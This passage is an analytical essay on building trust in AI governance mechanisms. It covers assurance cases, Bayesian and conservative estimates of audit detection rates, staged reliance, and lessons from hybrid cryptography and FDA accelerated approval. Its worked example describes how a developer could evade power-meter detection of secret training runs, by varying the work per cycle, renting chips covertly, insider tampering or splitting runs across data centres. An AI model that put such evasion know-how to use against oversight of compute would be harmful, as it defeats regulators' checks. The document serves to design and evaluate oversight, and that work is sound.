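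Europe's standards bodies have also shortened their process. Normally, members comment on a draft and then hold a formal vote on the revised text. Under the exceptional measures in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they can skip that vote if the first round goes well, and leave the comments for the next edition. Providers could then follow a standard with known but unfixed faults and still benefit from the presumption of conformity if the Commission accepts the standard.

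Supporters of early standards can answer that waiting has drawbacks too. Without a standard, every provider interprets the law for itself, and the people who write the next edition learn nothing from use. This is a good argument for early standards in quality management, where certifiers have decades of experience from other industries, but a weaker one for properties such as resistance to attack, where the test methods are new.

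An immature standard could create false confidence in biometric systems and also remove an outside check on them when it is most needed. Most providers of these systems would currently need assessment by a notified body, because the official standards do not yet cover all of the EU AI Act's requirements. Once the standards do, a provider that applies them in full may assess itself, even if the first edition is weak. The EU could keep requiring notified bodies until tests with deliberately planted faults have shown how well certifiers detect defects under the new standards.

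## Combining the evidence and extending trust in stages

A regulator who waits for one decisive proof that a new AI governance mechanism works will probably never get it. They are more likely to have some results from tests with planted faults, a short operating record and a few expert opinions about the design, each with known weaknesses. Engineers and statisticians have ways to combine such evidence, and regulators in other fields have ways to limit the damage if the resulting judgement is wrong.

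### A small assurance case

Engineers often set out such evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim to its evidence and states the assumptions. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) argue in *Assurance 2.0* that each step should be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if its supporting statements are. This is demanding, but it forces writers to state assumptions they might otherwise leave out.

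Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are facts that would undermine the argument. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone whose makers argue that it can fly safely in the current wind. Unexpected turbulence at higher altitude would defeat that argument. The paper recommends recording who found each defeater, what risk remains after the fix, and what change should prompt reviewers to revisit it.

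Suppose auditors claim they would detect an AI company secretly training a model on a large cluster of chips for a day. Their case might have four steps.

| Step | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The auditors know about every large cluster the company can use | Purchase records, suppliers' records, staff interviews | The company rents chips under another name |
| A power meter at each cluster would pick up the training | Simulations | Real data centres behave differently |
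| Nobody has altered the readings | Seals, surprise inspections | An insider helps the company |
| The auditors would follow up the alarm and recognise undeclared training | Staged training runs | False alarms have taught them to ignore the meter |

Some good recent evidence supports the second step. Most large training runs alternate about once a second between heavy computing and communication among the chips, so their power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) built a detector that follows this rhythm as it drifts. In simulations where the operator wasn't hiding anything, it recognised training in at least 96% of five-minute samples, with false alarms in 1%.

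They then tried eight ways to hide the training. The most effective, which varies the amount of work in each cycle, evaded the detector in up to 73% of five-minute samples. Over a whole day, though, the detector caught at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale training, hiding also required between 1.9 and 3.7 times as much computing to get the same result.

These figures come entirely from simulated data, and other work with a similar rhythm can also set off the detector. If the 87% holds in practice, the readings are genuine 95% of the time, and the auditors handle alarms correctly 90% of the time, they would detect about 74% of secret runs on the clusters they know about.

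The case depends on the first step's assumption that the auditors know about all the chips the company trains on. If the company trains on other chips, the auditors have no meter to read, and the detection rate falls from 74% to zero. They can't treat this as a random failure, because the company chooses where to train.

*How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and it attributes another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. A secret cluster of 100,000 chips would be only 3% of that remainder.

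Looking for large buildings with large electricity bills may not be enough to detect a training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that about 500 data centres already have a capacity above 10 megawatts, and that a developer could split a training run across several of them. It therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards. Baker and colleagues add that whistleblowers and custody records for chips could still work if a developer used many small clusters.

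Until auditors have such evidence, they should claim only that they would probably detect a secret run at the sites they monitor. That is still useful to a regulator, who then knows to spend additional money on finding chips rather than on better meters.

### Putting a number on mixed evidence

An assurance case shows how the evidence fits together, but not how much confidence it justifies. Bayesian statistics can help estimate that confidence. An assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for how good the mechanism might be, and updates it as results arrive.

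The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every detection rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *s* violations found and *f* missed, the expected detection rate is then:

(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

Suppose an audit method finds 20 of 20 planted faults. Trials differ from real use, so the assessor counts each result at half weight, as if the auditors had found 10 of 10. The expected detection rate is 11/12, or 92%. In the first period of real use, the auditors catch two violations and miss one, which is discovered another way. The assessor counts these results in full, so the expected rate falls to 13/15, or 87%. The lower limit that the true rate exceeds with 95% probability falls from 76% to 70%.

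Some readers will feel that the calculation is too forgiving, because one miss in three looks much worse than 87%. Whether it is depends on how much weight the planted faults should get. Giving them half weight is a judgement, and it may be generous.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) examines a similar problem with driverless cars, which is how much a safe record in winter should count towards a claim about summer. In its example, 1,000 trouble-free situations in winter counted as about 120 in summer, or roughly one-eighth as much. At that rate, the 20 planted faults would support an expected detection rate of only 77%, and the first period of use would lower it to 73%.

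Their exchange rate applies only to one example. It also assumes an assessor who is 90% confident that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving. Auditors usually have the opposite worry, that real violators may hide things better than testers do, so even one-eighth could be too much.

Some misses in real use will also stay secret. If half of all misses do, the one known miss suggests a total of two, which lowers the original estimate from 87% to 81%.

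### Assuming the worst

Using a uniform prior means making detailed assumptions about something nobody knows, even though the prior looks neutral. One such assumption is that there is exactly a 20% chance that the method misses fewer than 20% of violations. With little data, these assumptions can largely determine the answer.

Strigini, Littlewood, Zhao and others have developed an alternative called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the worst prior that fits those beliefs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to a system that may fail occasionally.

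Suppose the assessor has confidence *θ* that an audit method misses at most a fraction *ε* of violations, and wants to know whether it misses at most a larger fraction *p*. After *n* violations found and none missed, the worst-case probability that it does is:

*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

The worst-case prior assumes that if the method isn't excellent, it is barely unacceptable. Such a method would pass most tests, so it is the hardest kind of bad method to detect.

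If the assessor uses the same ten detections to assess whether the method misses at most 20%, the uniform prior gives a 91% probability. Starting with 20% confidence that the method misses at most 5% is more favourable than the uniform prior, yet the conservative formula then gives only 58%. Starting with 50% confidence gives 85%. Much of the 91% therefore came from the shape of the uniform prior.

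Conservative inference can also reduce the amount of testing if the starting confidence is high and well supported. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives an example for 95% confidence. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles without a death would fall to 69 million for an assessor already 90% confident that the cars are about a hundred times safer than required. The assessor needs good grounds for that starting confidence because it accounts for most of the final confidence.

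Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the prior that gives the most pessimistic answer to one question may not do so for another. An assessor who has cautiously estimated the miss rate therefore can't assume that the same prior will give a cautious prediction of whether the next 50 audits will go well.

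A deceiver is a more serious problem, because the method protects an assessor against a bad guess about a fixed detection rate, but not against somebody who changes the rate. Bishop and colleagues' version requires future cases to resemble past ones, and a deceiver deliberately makes them different. For example, an audit that catches eleven of twelve equally common kinds of violation has a detection rate of 92%, but the rate falls to zero if violators learn which kind it misses and commit only that kind.

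Assessors can partly deal with this by using the result against the most effective known way of cheating instead of the average result. The 87% in the assurance case is such a result. It doesn't cover a ninth way of hiding that nobody has tried, and assessors can't get a trustworthy probability for that from any prior.

### Relying on a mechanism in stages

Evidence that can't show a mechanism will work for decades may still be good enough to trust it for six months. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes this argument about new aircraft. When a new type is certified, nobody has enough evidence to predict its record over a lifetime that may include tens of millions of flights. But regulators only need confidence in a small fleet's first few months, which then provide evidence for the next few.

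Bishop and colleagues calculate that if an assessor starts out 92% confident that a system has no fault that could cause an accident, any period of accident-free use supports 95% confidence that another five times as much use will also be accident-free. If a company keeps adding vehicles at a steady rate, total use grows with the square of time, so reaching six times the use takes only √6, or about 2.4, times as long. After one accident-free year, the assessor would therefore have that confidence for roughly the next year and a half, rather than the next five years.

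Few people could honestly claim 92% confidence that an AI audit method has no serious faults. If they start with 52% confidence, a clean record supports 90% confidence in only half as many further audits, so ten successful audits would justify five more. Even this assumes that someone would notice a failure, so a new mechanism should at first run in parallel with an existing check.

A regulator could introduce the power meters from the assurance case like this:

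| Stage | What the meters decide | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | Nothing, since inspectors carry on as before | The meters detect 29 staged training runs in a row |
| Low stakes | Which sites the inspectors visit first | For a year, inspections of randomly chosen sites reveal no run that the meters missed |
| Limited reliance | Which sites can skip a routine inspection, for one year at a time | Each renewal requires new staged runs and a new red-team attack |

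The random inspections matter most in the second stage, because if inspectors went only where the meters raised an alarm, they would never discover what the meters had missed.

The regulator should also decide in advance what would reduce its reliance on a mechanism. A single miss is usually too strict a test, because a mechanism that detects 87% of violations has a 75% chance of missing at least one in ten staged tests. If the regulator instead withdrew a mechanism after four or more misses in ten tests, this one would have only a 3% chance of removal, while one that detected half of violations would have an 83% chance. But if a miss is caused by a flaw that every meter shares, the regulator should act at once, regardless of the number of misses.

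To apply rules like these, the regulator needs detailed records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examined records that count a safety monitor's errors without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers. They found that assessors who try to use such records cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. An AI regulator should therefore keep separate counts of missed violations and false alarms from the first day.

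Approval should also have an expiry date, but a date alone isn't enough when AI systems change every few weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit finding should state the conditions it depends on, and lapse automatically when an important condition no longer holds. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review. For example, if auditors had assumed that a company used only three data centres, their conclusion would lapse on the day it started using a fourth.

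### Using old and new ciphers together

Cryptographers can use a new method on a large scale without depending on it. Many web browsers now set up secure connections with two methods at once. One, X25519, dates from 2006 and has survived years of attack, but a large quantum computer could break it. The other, ML-KEM, is designed to resist quantum computers, and NIST published it as a standard in 2024.

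Each method gives the browser and the website a shared secret. They combine the two secrets into the key that encrypts the connection, and an attacker who has only one can't work out the key. If somebody finds a flaw in ML-KEM, users will be about as safe as they were before it was added, as SIKE's early users were.

Combining old and new methods adds some complexity and a little over two kilobytes of data per connection. Governments disagree about whether it is worthwhile. Germany's cybersecurity agency recommends it, while the US National Security Agency doesn't require it for the systems it oversees.

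A regulator can get a similar benefit by acting on an alarm from either the existing inspectors or the new meters. Even if the meters miss every violation, detection is then no worse than before. The comparison is weaker for other kinds of failure, because false alarms from the two checks add up and a meter that leaks a company's secrets does the same damage however good the inspectors are. The protection also disappears if the regulator cuts the inspectors' budget because the meters seem to be working.

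### What happened with accelerated drug approval

The United States has used staged reliance for medicines since 1992. Under accelerated approval, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets companies sell drugs for serious diseases based on indirect evidence. For example, a drug may shrink tumours, which makes it reasonably likely that patients will live longer. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether they do. Catching planted faults is similarly indirect evidence, because regulators care about catching real violations.

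The programme has helped many patients. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reports that half of the accelerated approvals granted from 1992 to 2021 became full approvals, typically after about three years. One study it cites estimates that early access to cancer drugs had gained patients 263,000 years of life by 2022.

But many confirmatory trials came late. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general found that 104 drugs had incomplete trials, and that the trials for 35 of them were past their original completion date. According to BioPharma Dive, the trial of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, finished 64 months late and did not confirm any benefit. A later count of cancer drugs in *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found 18 of 67 past their deadline.

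Indirect evidence was often a poor guide too. *The therapeutic futility paradox* cites a study of 46 cancer drug uses with more than five years of follow-up, in which only 43% had shown a clinical benefit in later trials. Some of the others may work, since a trial can be too small or badly designed to show a benefit, but doctors had been prescribing them for years without knowing whether they did.

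Congress reformed the programme in late 2022. The FDA can now require the confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. Companies must report progress every six months instead of every year, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval.

Starting the trial early makes sense because patients who can already buy the drug have little reason to join a trial and risk getting a placebo. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that trials begun before approval finished sooner, although companies with better drugs may also have been more ready to start early. AI audits could have the same problem, because a company has a good reason to host planted-fault tests while it waits for a regulator to accept a method, and much less reason afterwards.

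Withdrawals also seem to have become faster. Companies have contested only three withdrawals. The two before the reform took 11 and 30 months, and the one after it took seven. For cancer drugs, the average time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024. That comparison may overstate the improvement, because if the researchers grouped drugs by approval date, a drug approved in 2020 could not yet have taken nine years to be withdrawn.

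### When provisional arrangements become permanent

Critics of staged reliance can point to Exondys 51, a drug for a fatal muscle disease in which patients lack the protein dystrophin. Key FDA staff thought a drug would have to restore at least 10% of the normal level to be reasonably likely to help, but in 2016 the FDA approved Exondys 51 on results below 1%. Its maker, Sarepta, missed the deadline for confirming a benefit but still sells it. In November 2025, Sarepta reported that two similar drugs had shown no significant benefit in their confirmatory trials, and it plans to seek full approval for them anyway.

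People come to depend on a provisional approval. The company earns money from the drug, and patients with no alternative will fight to keep it. In 2025 the FDA told Sarepta to stop shipping another treatment, Elevidys, after several patients died of liver failure. Families protested, and the FDA let patients who could still walk have it again. Regulators may also resist limits on their own discretion. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* recommended that the FDA define when its own expert council must advise on an application. The FDA disagreed and had not adopted the recommendation when the inspector general's office closed it in May 2026.

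People would come to depend on an AI mechanism in the same way. Companies would plan their releases around an accepted audit, auditors would hire staff, and ministers would tell the public that the problem was under control. If a regulator then found that the audit had a low detection rate, it would have to disappoint all of them.

Defenders of staged reliance can reply that much of the better evidence will never exist unless the mechanism is used. They can also argue that the drug programme's worst cases came from its weak defaults. Approval continued when a trial was late, and the FDA had to fight to remove a drug. If approval expired unless renewed, the company would have to produce the evidence or lose the benefit.

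This reply is persuasive if the default hurts the party that controls the evidence, and AI governance could easily get that wrong. A drug company loses sales when its drug's approval lapses, but an AI company might simply face one check fewer when approval of an audit method lapses, and could welcome that. So whatever the mechanism made possible should lapse too. If a state may run a large data centre because meters monitor it, and nobody has shown this year that the meters still work, the inspectors should return or the data centre should stop operating.
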